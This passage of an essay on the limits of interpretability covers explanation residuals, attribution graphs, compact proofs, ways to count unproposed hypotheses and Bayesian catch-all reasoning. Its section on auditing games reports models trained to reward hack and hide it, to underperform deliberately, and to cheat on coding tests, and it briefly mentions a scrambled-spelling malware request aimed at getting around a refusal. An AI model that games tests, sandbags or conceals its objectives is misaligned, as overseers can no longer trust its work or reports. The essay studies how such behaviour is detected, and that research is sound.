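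The choice of units can also make a residual look trivial or severe. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple parts chosen to minimize how many the model needs on any given input. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, they found about 10,000 parts in use, of which about 205 mattered for a typical token.

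They measured the residual as an increase in loss, and also found the point in training at which the original model had performed equally well.

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of the original's training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unneeded parts mostly or wholly removed | 2.94–3.02 | 8–12% |

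Keeping only the model's "needed" parts raises its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which makes it about as good as the original was after 10% of its training. This is still a respectable result for the field. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 10% for GPT-4 when a sparse autoencoder replaced one of its layers, although percentages for such different models are hard to compare.

### Error nodes

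Anthropic's attribution graphs show, for individual prompts, the part of a model's computation that an explanation leaves over. Each graph shows which features were active on a prompt and how they influenced each other and the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) builds these graphs by training a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate the model's MLP layers. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the error was 11.5%. On test prompts that excluded the easiest cases, replacing the smaller model's MLP layers with the imitation left the most likely next token unchanged only half the time.

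For each prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing amounts back as "error nodes". The graph then reproduces the model's answer exactly, but it doesn't explain where the error nodes come from. In one example, about 61% of the influence on the answer came from the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes.

Where the error nodes fall can matter more than their overall share. In one test, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They weren't surprised, since the prompt looked very different from typical text. People trying to get around a model's safeguards often write prompts like this.

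Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimated, from impression rather than measurement, that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They added that even their successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Checking against a known list

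Researchers can also list things a model knows and check whether each has a feature. Anthropic did this with the London boroughs in 2024. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest autoencoder. For each borough, they gave the model a prompt containing its name, took the five most active features and had Claude describe them. A person then judged whether any description was specific to that borough.

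The researchers ran similar checks on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that the missing concepts were the rarer ones. A concept had about an even chance of getting its own feature if its frequency in the training text was roughly 1 divided by the number of features in use. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with about a billion features in use for an even chance of getting its own.

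A check like this can detect gaps that would barely change the percentage of variation explained. But an autoencoder that lacks a feature for a concept may still capture the information. For example, an autoencoder with no feature for New York City could still identify it by combining the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state".

It can also be unclear whether there was anything to find. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before it starts the line, but they found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, their tool may have missed the features, or Haiku may not have planned the rhyme.

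The more basic limitation is that somebody has to write the list, and they can include only concepts they know. The autoencoder is missing some boroughs, but people already had names for them. In 1868, nobody could have checked whether an account of heredity covered Galton's stirp, because nobody had thought of it yet. The link with frequency suggests that a rare unknown concept will probably lack a feature, but researchers can't look up the frequency of a concept they don't know.

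### When small errors add up

Most of these scores are averages. Compact proofs instead use an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy, assuming the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* tested this approach on 151 one-layer transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The explanation is that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output.

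This explanation leaves almost nothing out by the usual test, but it did less well when judged by the proofs. It treats the positions of the numbers as unimportant, and deleting the part of the attention calculation that depends on position changed average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%.

| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list of numbers | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
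| Split the network into three paths and check each fully | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Rely more heavily on the explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

The last proof needs about 67 million times less computation than the first, but it guarantees only 70% accuracy. The researchers attribute the gap to "compounding structureless errors". Some parts of the network look like noise, and if nobody knows how they combine, a proof has to assume they all push towards the wrong answer.

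Suppose there are 100 such parts, and each can raise or lower the right answer's lead by 1 point. If they act independently, they mostly cancel out and the total is typically around 10 points, but in the worst case it is 100. A network whose right answer leads by 50 points would almost never make a mistake, but the proof could not guarantee anything. Larger networks have more of these parts, and errors in early layers can grow as they pass through later ones.

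Wu and colleagues partly succeeded in extending compact proofs to the permutation networks, but those networks are still tiny. The parameter decomposition gives some idea of how hard it would be to do the same for a real language model. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the most damaging way to weaken parts their method had marked as unneeded on each input. They measured the damage with KL divergence, which is 0 when two models make identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 40.2 after 320.

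A proof that used no other information about these parts would have to allow for at least that much damage, so it could not give a useful guarantee. This does not make the decomposition wrong, and Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a good decomposition should withstand every such attack. But to prove much about even this small model, researchers would need to understand how the leftover parts interact, which the explanation was supposed to let them ignore.

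### No residual, but a rival

An explanation can also leave no residual and still be wrong. Suppose a network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 5, and researchers test all 36 pairs. The explanation "it adds them" predicts every output. But the network might add like a clock, going back to 0 after 11. The largest total in the test is 10, so both explanations predict the same outputs. Researchers who haven't thought of clock addition will find no sign of it in the results. The two explanations differ only for larger inputs such as 6 and 6, where ordinary addition gives 12 and clock addition gives 0.

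Measuring internal activity as well as outputs makes such mistakes less likely but does not rule them out. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their imitation could reproduce the model's activations perfectly on its training text and still compute something different, and that the difference would show up only on other kinds of text. They tested for this by making the same changes to the imitation and the real model. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers.

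A residual also can't reveal a gap in something the method never tries to explain. Attribution graphs copy the model's attention patterns without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, and it answered B. The graph traced this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. That step depended on attention patterns, which the graph had copied, so the omission did not produce an error node.

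An explanation can also look complete because its omissions cancel out. If two parts of a network push the output in opposite directions, removing both may leave the output unchanged, even though removing either one alone would change it. Bushnaq and colleagues designed their method to avoid this by testing many combinations of removals.

Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on GPT-2 from different random starting points and found that, on average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one had no close match in another. This illustrates a related problem, non-identifiability: the autoencoders reconstruct the same activations with different features, so a low residual is no reason to prefer one set over the other.

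The residual limits how much better an unknown explanation could be. If the accepted explanation predicts 98% of outputs, no rival can beat it by more than 2 percentage points on the same test. Researchers can use a large, persistent residual to detect that a better-fitting explanation is missing, and study the failures for clues about what it is. But the residual can't reveal a rival that fits the same tests equally well, even if the two explanations make very different predictions outside those tests.

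## Can the hypotheses nobody has proposed be counted?

Residuals come from comparing an explanation with a network, but the hypotheses that investigators propose are also evidence of how many are missing. If several investigators work separately and keep arriving at the same few hypotheses, there may not be many more to find, but there probably are if each proposes something different. Ecologists and software engineers use this idea to estimate how many species or bugs they have missed, and interpretability researchers could borrow their methods.

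### Why not ask the investigators?

Psychologists have found that people tend to judge poorly whether their own list of hypotheses is complete. Asking investigators would therefore be easier than counting the missing hypotheses, but probably unreliable.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), showed experienced mechanics a diagram of reasons a car might not start. It had seven main branches, including the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". One group saw the whole diagram and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged under each branch. Another group did the same with a diagram that left out three branches. If those three cover 40 of the 100 failures, the second group should add 40 to "all other problems". Mechanics and students were both largely insensitive to the omission. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in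 Fault-Trees*, later tested three possible reasons. People may be unable to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs under, or trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important.

Those mechanics were judging someone else's list, but people also overestimate how complete their own lists are. *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980) reports this in a summary of three years of experiments. In one of them, described in *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*, Mehle asked professional mechanics and undergraduates who knew something about cars to name possible causes of a fault. The mechanics named an average of 3.36 causes per problem and the undergraduates 3.43. Together, the participants named 17.8 per problem, and Mehle used a mathematical model to estimate that 21.5 were possible. The average participant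 therefore named about a sixth of the estimated total.

Participants were still confident when they estimated the probability that their own list contained the true cause. If all their estimates had been right, the pooled causes would have had a total probability of 5.04, but the maximum possible is 1.

Mehle could not tell whether the causes people missed were likely ones. In another experiment, people listed the possible degree subjects of a student based on courses the student had taken, and the researchers could check the lists against true probabilities from the university's enrolment records. Lists by professional curriculum advisers had a 51% chance of including the right subject, compared with 48% for lists by other students. A list of every subject with a probability of at least 2% would have had an 89% chance.

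Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, suggests why expertise helps so little. An engineer who judges that a safety analysis is complete is probably comparing it with earlier analyses and their typical omissions. To learn to do this, the engineer needs to find out what was missing from many past analyses. Interpretability researchers rarely get that feedback, because nobody can show them the full list of explanations for a language model's behaviour.

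### Three ways to count

The first method treats hypotheses like species. Suppose 20 people independently propose an explanation of the same mechanism, and their proposals fall into eight kinds. Eight people propose the most common kind, four propose the next, two propose each of another two kinds, and one proposes each of the remaining four.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next proposal will be new is the number of kinds that came up once, divided by the number of proposals:

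4 ÷ 20 = 20%

The reason is that four of the 20 proposals are each the only one of their kind, so any of those four would have introduced a new kind if it had come last.

The Chao estimate goes further and gives a total:

kinds in all = kinds seen + (kinds seen once)² ÷ (2 × kinds seen twice) = 8 + 16 ÷ 4 = 12

The formula's derivation assumes that every kind is equally easy to think of. If people propose each kind λ times on average, the numbers of kinds proposed zero times, once and twice are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the second term and dividing by twice the third gives 1, the first term, so the same calculation with the real counts gives the number of kinds never proposed. Some explanations are much harder to think of than others, which makes the true number of missing kinds larger than the formula gives, so 12 is more safely read as a minimum.

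The second method, capture-recapture, takes its name from catching animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. Suppose one team lists six hypotheses and another lists five, with three in common. The second team found half of the first team's hypotheses. If it also found half of all the hypotheses there are, its five imply a total of ten:

6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10

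Between them the teams listed eight, so they missed two.

In the third method, seeding, researchers plant mechanisms in a network and ask investigators who don't know about them to look for mechanisms of any sort. If the investigators find eight of the ten planted mechanisms and 12 natural ones, and they are equally good at finding both kinds, then there are 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 natural mechanisms and the investigators missed three of them.

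Interpretability researchers already test their methods on planted mechanisms and behaviours. The other two methods have only been proposed for explanations of a mechanism, partly because the data are missing. A published study usually defends one explanation. The first two accounts of the permutation networks shared no explanation, so a capture-recapture estimate would divide by zero. Probably no mechanism has received twenty independent explanations, though AI agents could now produce that many cheaply.

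### How well has this worked for software?

The closest precedent for the species method is in software testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program millions of random inputs to try to make it crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal and the path it takes through the code as its species. In one example, Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on an image-reading library for a week.

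| Time | Paths found | Paths seen once | Paths seen twice | Chance that the next input takes a new path | Estimated paths in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | about 6,370 |
| 24 hours | about 5,090 | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | about 5,200 |
| 1 week | 5,392 | not reported | not reported | not reported | 5,408 |

After 24 hours, the estimated total number of paths was within 4% of the final one. The estimate of how many paths were still missing, which matters more to anyone worried about omissions, was much less accurate. It implied about 110, but the fuzzer went on to find about 300 more. Across six programs, the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. With 20 proposals instead of 100 million inputs, we should expect much larger errors.

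Böhme also tried to forecast how much of the library's code the fuzzer would reach. After ten minutes it had reached 70.5%. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the fuzzer reached 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to the way the fuzzer adapts its inputs based on what it discovered with earlier ones. The number of hypotheses in a research field might jump in a similar way when somebody introduces a new concept, and counts of earlier proposals would not predict the increase.

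The week of fuzzing produced no crashes. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the Good–Turing estimate is still useful here, because an input that exposes the first error must also be something new, so the chance of an error is no higher than the chance of something new. The same reasoning applies to explanations. If the accepted explanation has beaten all seven of its rivals, the chance that the next proposal from the same sort of person will beat it is at most about 20%. This limit applies only to the next proposal, and a better explanation could exist even if that proposal has almost no chance of being it.

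Software engineers began using capture-recapture in 1992. Several inspectors read the same document separately, and the overlap between their lists of defects gives an estimate of how many they all missed. The estimates tend to be too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that software inspection doesn't fully meet, and propose a correction based on experience from earlier inspections. Runeson and Wohlin (1998), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*, found that such a correction gave significantly better estimates. Interpretability researchers could not use this approach yet, because they would need past cases in which somebody eventually established the full number of explanations.

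The number of inspectors matters too. According to *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and it then substantially underestimates the number of defects. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others, and that more experience of using the method in practice is needed. The two-team example above illustrates the idea, but an estimate from only two teams would be unreliable.

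### The same autoencoder, trained twice

In interpretability, researchers have come closest to trying these methods with sparse autoencoders. Each training run starts from random numbers set by a seed, so runs with different seeds are like repeated catches from the same lake.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that two runs on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Features that appeared in only one run were often interpretable, so a single run probably misses many that a researcher would want. For two runs of 100 features with 30 in common, capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 333. The two runs together would have found 170 of these, or about half.

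*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trains many autoencoders that differ only in their random seed and estimates the probability that each feature in one will reappear in another. It also pools the features from several runs, removes the duplicates and uses the result to initialize new autoencoders. This is nearly the species method, applied to features instead of explanations.

Both studies need a rule for when two features count as the same. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* requires their directions to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means they point the same way. But features that point in similar directions may affect the network differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore also tests whether removing a feature and removing its match have the same effect on the output. In the image model DINOv2,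 the share of pairs that passed this test rose between layers 6 and 11. The paper recommends reporting the number of matches under each standard.

Explanations are harder to sort than features. Researchers disagree, for instance, about whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm or two. With small samples, a single decision of this kind can change the estimate completely. These are the 20 proposals again, with different views about which ones match:

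| Grouping | Kinds seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next is new | Estimated kinds in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 4 | 2 | 20% | 12 |
| Two single proposals turn out to be the same kind | 7 | 2 | 3 | 10% | about 8 |
| One matching pair turns out to be two kinds | 9 | 6 | 1 | 30% | 27 |

The Good–Turing figure changes in proportion to the disagreement, but the estimated total ranges from 8 to 27. Researchers who apply these estimates to explanations should decide how to judge whether two proposals are the same before they see any, and should trust the estimated chance that the next proposal is new more than the estimated total.

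The count also gives equal weight to good and bad hypotheses. Four missing kinds of hypothesis may all fail the first test. Counting only the proposals that pass the same causal tests as the accepted explanation would be more informative, but it would leave fewer proposals and make the estimates even less stable.

### Planting something to find

Seeding at least partly avoids the problem of matching, because researchers know what they planted. For example, they can compile a short program into the weights of a small network and check whether a method recovers it. Khan and colleagues tested their agent similarly, on small networks with known circuits. Even with the best language model, it mislabelled about a fifth of the components.

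Auditing games are the equivalent for language models. Researchers train a model to have a hidden trait, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to reward hack (get a high score in training without doing what the trainers wanted) and then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. In another game, investigators who could only prompt the models could not identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

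A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards its members know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent, which they could run repeatedly. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which gave them 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

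The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its runs with only an ordinary chat interface. Its success rate rose to 58.0% with the most useful tool, which had a second AI model write many varied openings for the first model to continue. Tools for examining the network's internals were less effective. Sparse autoencoders helped little on average, although in one set of models they increased how often the agent found a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16.

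When the agent failed, it often had the evidence it needed. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never considered that the model might be cheating. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent read summaries that described exactly this and concluded that the model was a sycophant. In both cases the agent lacked the right hypothesis, and a better tool for collecting evidence would not have supplied it.

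These games measure whether investigators can say what a model does, which is easier than explaining how the model does it. An agent can discover that a model flatters people without explaining the mechanism. The 58% figure therefore probably overestimates how often investigators would find the right mechanism, even in these models.

### Do planted mechanisms resemble natural ones?

To estimate how many natural mechanisms investigators have missed, we have to assume that planted ones are equally hard to find. *AuditBench* gives good reason to doubt this, because even its planted behaviours varied in difficulty. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in their training. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, while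 the hardest had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing.

Suppose investigators have found ten natural problems in a model. The first success rate implies a total of about 19, and the second implies 45. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which way of planting a behaviour best matches the difficulty of auditing future models, so nobody knows which figure to use.

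Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Researchers add them through brief extra training on one narrow subject, and earlier work found that this changes a small and readable part of a model's internals. A trait that developed over the whole of training could be spread more widely. Compiled programs are probably even less natural. Few programmers would have thought to build the 45 permutation networks that fit none of the three published accounts. On the other hand, the models in *AuditBench* were trained to hide what they were doing, while most natural mechanisms presumably developed without such training.

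Even with better planting, researchers can only plant mechanisms that somebody has already thought of. Planting can therefore show how often investigators overlook familiar mechanisms, such as flattery or cheating on tests, but not how often they overlook mechanisms nobody has conceived. Researchers could get somewhat closer to measuring this by planting mechanisms that the investigators have no concept for. For example, a mathematician could build a network around cosets and give it to investigators who have never studied group theory. If investigators found far fewer of these mechanisms than of familiar ones, the difference would give a rough measure of how much lacking a concept hinders discovery.

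### What would more varied proposers change?

The species method and capture-recapture both assume that proposals are independent. Suppose there are ten hypotheses, but two teams have read the same papers and trained in the same laboratories. The first team lists six hypotheses, and the second lists five of the same six. Capture-recapture then gives 6 × 5 ÷ 5 = 6, which implies that the teams have missed nothing. Shared training increases the overlap between lists, which makes them look more complete than they are. Interpretability is a small field, and the same people often work on several related accounts, as happened with the clock account and the first permutation account.

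Twenty runs of one language model are even less independent than 20 researchers. When Hewitt and colleagues prompted Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always output 5 or 7. If 100 guesses contained only those two numbers, each more than once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new number would be zero because no number appeared exactly once, even though seven other numbers were possible. Researchers who use AI agents to propose explanations should therefore expect every run to miss the same ones, and should use several different models if they want the count to be informative.

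Independent proposals are better than group discussion for finding hypotheses, as well as for counting them. In the degree-subject task, one person's list had a 33.5% chance of containing the right answer. The chance rose to 42.7% for groups of four who discussed the problem, and to 54.0% for the combined lists of four people who had worked alone. Gettys and colleagues estimated that a group of four in discussion did only as well as 1.8 people working separately.

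An existing hypothesis can also narrow people's thinking. Gettys and colleagues asked people to consider an unknown place that has unusual smells, opens only in business hours, and is somewhere most people spend only a short time. People first told that it might be a bakery tended to suggest restaurants and flower shops, while those told that it might be a dump tended to suggest chemical plants and sewage works. The bias practically disappeared among people who thought of a place that fitted the clues "for another reason".

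Something similar happened to the agent in *AuditBench* when it could read reports from Petri, an automated tool that had already tested the models. It asked the models about a third as many questions of its own, and in half of the runs where it read the reports, it used those questions to test ideas from the reports. With the reports, it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Pooling runs with and without the reports would have worked better than giving every agent the reports.

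More varied proposers would reduce the overlap between lists and so raise the estimates, possibly too far. If one team considers only single neurons and another only directions that combine many neurons, they might list six and five hypotheses with just one in common. The formula would then give a total of 30, mostly because the teams had divided the work. Ideally, proposers would differ in background but remain free to suggest anything.

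Even then, the estimates would cover only what these proposers might eventually think of. Böhme makes the equivalent point about fuzzing, where every estimate applies only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. If an explanation needs a concept that no proposer has, as may happen when a network uses concepts its investigators lack, none of them will propose it, and the counts will not reflect it. Sparse autoencoders have the same limitation because the method assumes that a concept is a direction, whatever the seed. A thousand more runs would not reveal a mechanism that this assumption excludes.

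Researchers could test how much an estimate depends on who proposed the explanations by adding a different kind of proposer. Suppose 20 people produce eight kinds of explanation, from which the researchers estimate a total of 12. They then bring in mathematicians from another field, or an AI system that had no part in the first round, and use the same rule to decide which explanations count as the same kind. If the newcomers add two or three kinds, the estimate of 12 looks reasonable. If they add 15, the estimate mainly reflected how the first 20 people think.

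## How much belief should be reserved for explanations nobody has stated?

Even if nobody can count the missing explanations, researchers might still estimate the probability that the true one is among them. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing degrees of belief in response to evidence, looks like the natural tool. Each hypothesis has a prior, which is its probability before the evidence comes in, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Together they give the posterior, its probability afterwards:

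posterior of H = (prior of H × likelihood under H) ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood over all the hypotheses)

The hypotheses in the sum have to cover every possibility. A list of stated explanations rarely does, so researchers have to add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the stated ones is true. They then need the probability of the evidence under the catch-all, which nobody knows.

### A worked example

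Suppose researchers have two candidate algorithms for a network, A and B. They give each a prior of 0.45 and leave 0.1 for the catch-all. An intervention then produces a result that has a probability of 0.9 under A, 0.3 under B and some unknown probability L under the catch-all:

posterior of A = (0.45 × 0.9) ÷ (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.3 + 0.1 × L) = 0.405 ÷ (0.54 + 0.1 × L)

The table compares this with a more cautious team that gives the catch-all 0.5 and each algorithm 0.25.

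| L | Posterior of A, catch-all prior 0.1 | Posterior of A, catch-all prior 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

For the first team, A is probably true whatever the value of L. For the cautious team, A could be probably true or probably false, depending on L. After the result, both teams agree that A is three times as probable as B, but whether to believe A depends on two numbers that the experiment doesn't supply.

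Further tests can raise the posterior of A only up to a limit. Suppose A passes so many that B is effectively ruled out. Explanations in the catch-all that fit badly are ruled out too, but some may predict every result as well as A does. If these had a tenth of the catch-all's prior, the posterior of A levels off at about 0.98 for the first team and 0.83 for the cautious one. If they had all of it, the limits are 0.82 and 0.33. The prior probability of explanations that would pass the same tests therefore matters most, and neither team can learn it from A passing those tests.

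*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting how uncertain an explanation is, but this uncertainty is relative to a statistical model that the researchers have assumed. The error bars therefore don't account for the chance that the assumed model excludes the best explanation.

### Where could L come from?

Statisticians noticed the difficulty early. In a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015), George Barnard argued that people can calculate the probability of data only under very well-defined hypotheses. Dennis Lindley called this a "red herring". He held that a posterior concerns only the hypotheses people have suggested, and that statisticians would add a new one if somebody proposed it.

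Wesley Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, agreed with Barnard about the difficulty and called the likelihood under the catch-all "utterly intractable". The catch-all covers every theory nobody has conceived, so we would have to foresee the future of science to work out what it predicts.

Interpretability researchers can do a little better by training networks in which their hypothesis is false. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained networks to which the coset account cannot apply and repeated the coset interventions on them. The absolute-value intervention still gave the same result. In effect, they measured L for one class of alternatives and found that it was high. This method works only for alternatives that somebody knows how to produce.

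### Reserving belief, or only comparing

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested reserving some belief for the catch-all. As Salmon describes the reasoning, serious scientists' hypotheses sometimes succeed, so none should get a prior close to zero. But science is difficult, and often nobody had yet conceived the successful theory when scientists were choosing among the others. The stated hypotheses should therefore get fairly low priors and the catch-all a fairly high one.

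Accounts of Shimony's proposal differ on whether the catch-all should get a number. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, report that Shimony advised against it. Without a number, researchers can't calculate the posterior of any stated explanation. But if they assign one, as the philosopher John Earman objected, each new theory has to take its prior from what remains in the catch-all. If the catch-all starts at 0.1 and each new theory takes half of the remainder, the tenth gets about 0.0001. Its prior then depends on when somebody thought of it, which has no bearing on whether it is true.

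Salmon's own solution was to stop asking how probable a theory is and only compare it with others:

posterior of A ÷ posterior of B = (prior of A ÷ prior of B) × (likelihood under A ÷ likelihood under B)

The catch-all cancels out, which is why both teams in the example agreed on a ratio of three to one. This comparison is sound, but it answers a much smaller question, as one of Salmon's own examples shows. Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases, as Copernicus's system predicted and Ptolemy's ruled out. Someone comparing only those two would have had to choose Copernicus with certainty. But Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles a stationary earth, predicted the same phases. It also explained why astronomers could not detect any yearly shift in the stars' positions. Salmon thinks Tycho's system was clearly the best available until Newton.

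### When a new explanation arrives

Lindley's promise to bring in new hypotheses is hard to keep if the stated hypotheses already share all the probability, because a new hypothesis then starts with a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore propose an "open-minded" version of Bayesian reasoning, which they explain with a story about a food inspector.

An inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of containing it if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of this result is 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about 3 in 10,000 for a careless one, so if she began undecided, carelessness is now over three million times as probable. But even a careless kitchen would hardly ever produce five positives, so she starts to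 wonder whether her test strips were contaminated, which would have made the result certain. If she had considered contamination and carelessness equally probable before the tests, contamination would now be 3,125 times as probable as carelessness.

In the open-minded version, the catch-all has a prior and a likelihood, but neither is given a value. When the inspector thinks of the strips, she splits that hypothesis off from the catch-all, decides what prior it should have had, and applies the old evidence to it. The ratios between the probabilities of her earlier hypotheses don't change. The rest of the time, she ignores the catch-all and reasons as if one of her stated hypotheses were true.

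Wenmackers and Romeijn accept the drawback that all her conclusions are conditional. She can say that if the truth is on her list, the strips are probably contaminated. But someone deciding whether to rely on an explanation usually wants a conclusion without that condition.

The method also does not specify when to look for a new hypothesis. The inspector became suspicious because both of her hypotheses fitted badly. A large residual might alert an interpretability team in the same way. If she had believed that careless kitchens infect 90% of their dishes, five positives would have had a probability of 0.59, and she would probably have closed the restaurant without considering the strips.

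Ordinary Bayesian reasoning guarantees that someone whose list of hypotheses includes the true one will come to favour it with enough evidence. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded version loses this guarantee, and offers a repair. The problem is that people can keep inventing false hypotheses to fit the data they already have. An explanation that someone devises after seeing the results of a set of interventions should therefore get little credit for predicting those results, and should be tested on new interventions.

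Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object to keeping the old probability ratios fixed as a general rule. Suppose your partner claims to be working late, but you see them enter your best friend's house. You conclude that the two are having an affair and are not just good friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning your birthday party. This new possibility makes friendship more probable relative to an affair. Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may be defensible for competing scientific theories of the kind Wenmackers and Romeijn discuss. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to similar counterexamples by proposing that people first revise which possibilities they recognise, and only then extend their beliefs to the new ones.

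The Othello network was more like the birthday party than the test strips. Once somebody thought of labeling the pieces "mine" and "yours", the failure of the first linear probes was much weaker evidence against a linear code, so the relative probabilities of two hypotheses already on the list had to change.

### Learning from past surprises

Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that anyone can make sense of a catch-all that covers every other way the world might be. de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends such catch-alls against the charge that they are defective. The dispute matters less in practice because Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, accept a narrower version. Their "subjective" catch-all stands for whatever a person suspects they have left out, and the person can judge its probability from past surprises in similar situations. For example, Australians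 released a moth in the 1920s to destroy an invasive cactus. It worked, but other imported pest controls ended badly, so anyone planning another release has reason to expect consequences that are not on their list.

Steele and Stefánsson add a rule for choosing how much probability to reserve for unstated explanations. Suppose you give sunshine a probability of 0.4, cloud 0.4, and some weather you haven't thought of 0.2. If you expect to give this other weather more than 0.2 once you realise what it is, you should raise its probability now. More generally, your present belief should equal the average of the beliefs you expect to have when the only change is that you are aware of more possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson argue that a bookmaker could exploit anyone who breaks this rule.

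An interpretability team could apply this to a mechanism it has just accepted. Suppose the team thinks there is a 70% chance that another year of thought would turn up nothing important, in which case it would leave 0.05 of its belief outside the present list. It sees a 30% chance of finding a serious new explanation, in which case it would put 0.65 outside. The team should reserve the average today, which is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.23. These inputs are guesses, but a team that wrote them down for many mechanisms could check them against what happened. The displaced mechanisms described earlier are too few to determine the figure, but they make a very small catch-all hard to defend for claims about how a network computes something, as opposed to claims about what information it uses.

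### When a search finds no rivals

Sometimes scientists look hard for an alternative to their theory and don't find one. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask whether this failure is evidence for the theory. They have in mind fields such as string theory, whose characteristic predictions are far beyond the reach of present experiments. Their model has four variables:

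- **T** is whether the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- **F** is whether scientists have failed to find an alternative.
- **Y** is the number of alternatives that exist, including those nobody has found. They must meet the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make distinguishable predictions about future experiments.
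- **D** is the difficulty of finding alternatives, including the limits of the scientists' abilities and equipment.

The theory itself makes no prediction about what scientists will think of, so F can bear on T only through Y. If few alternatives exist, a search is more likely to fail, and the theory that scientists already have is more likely to be adequate. A failed search is therefore evidence that alternatives are few, and so indirectly evidence for the theory. The proof needs five assumptions:

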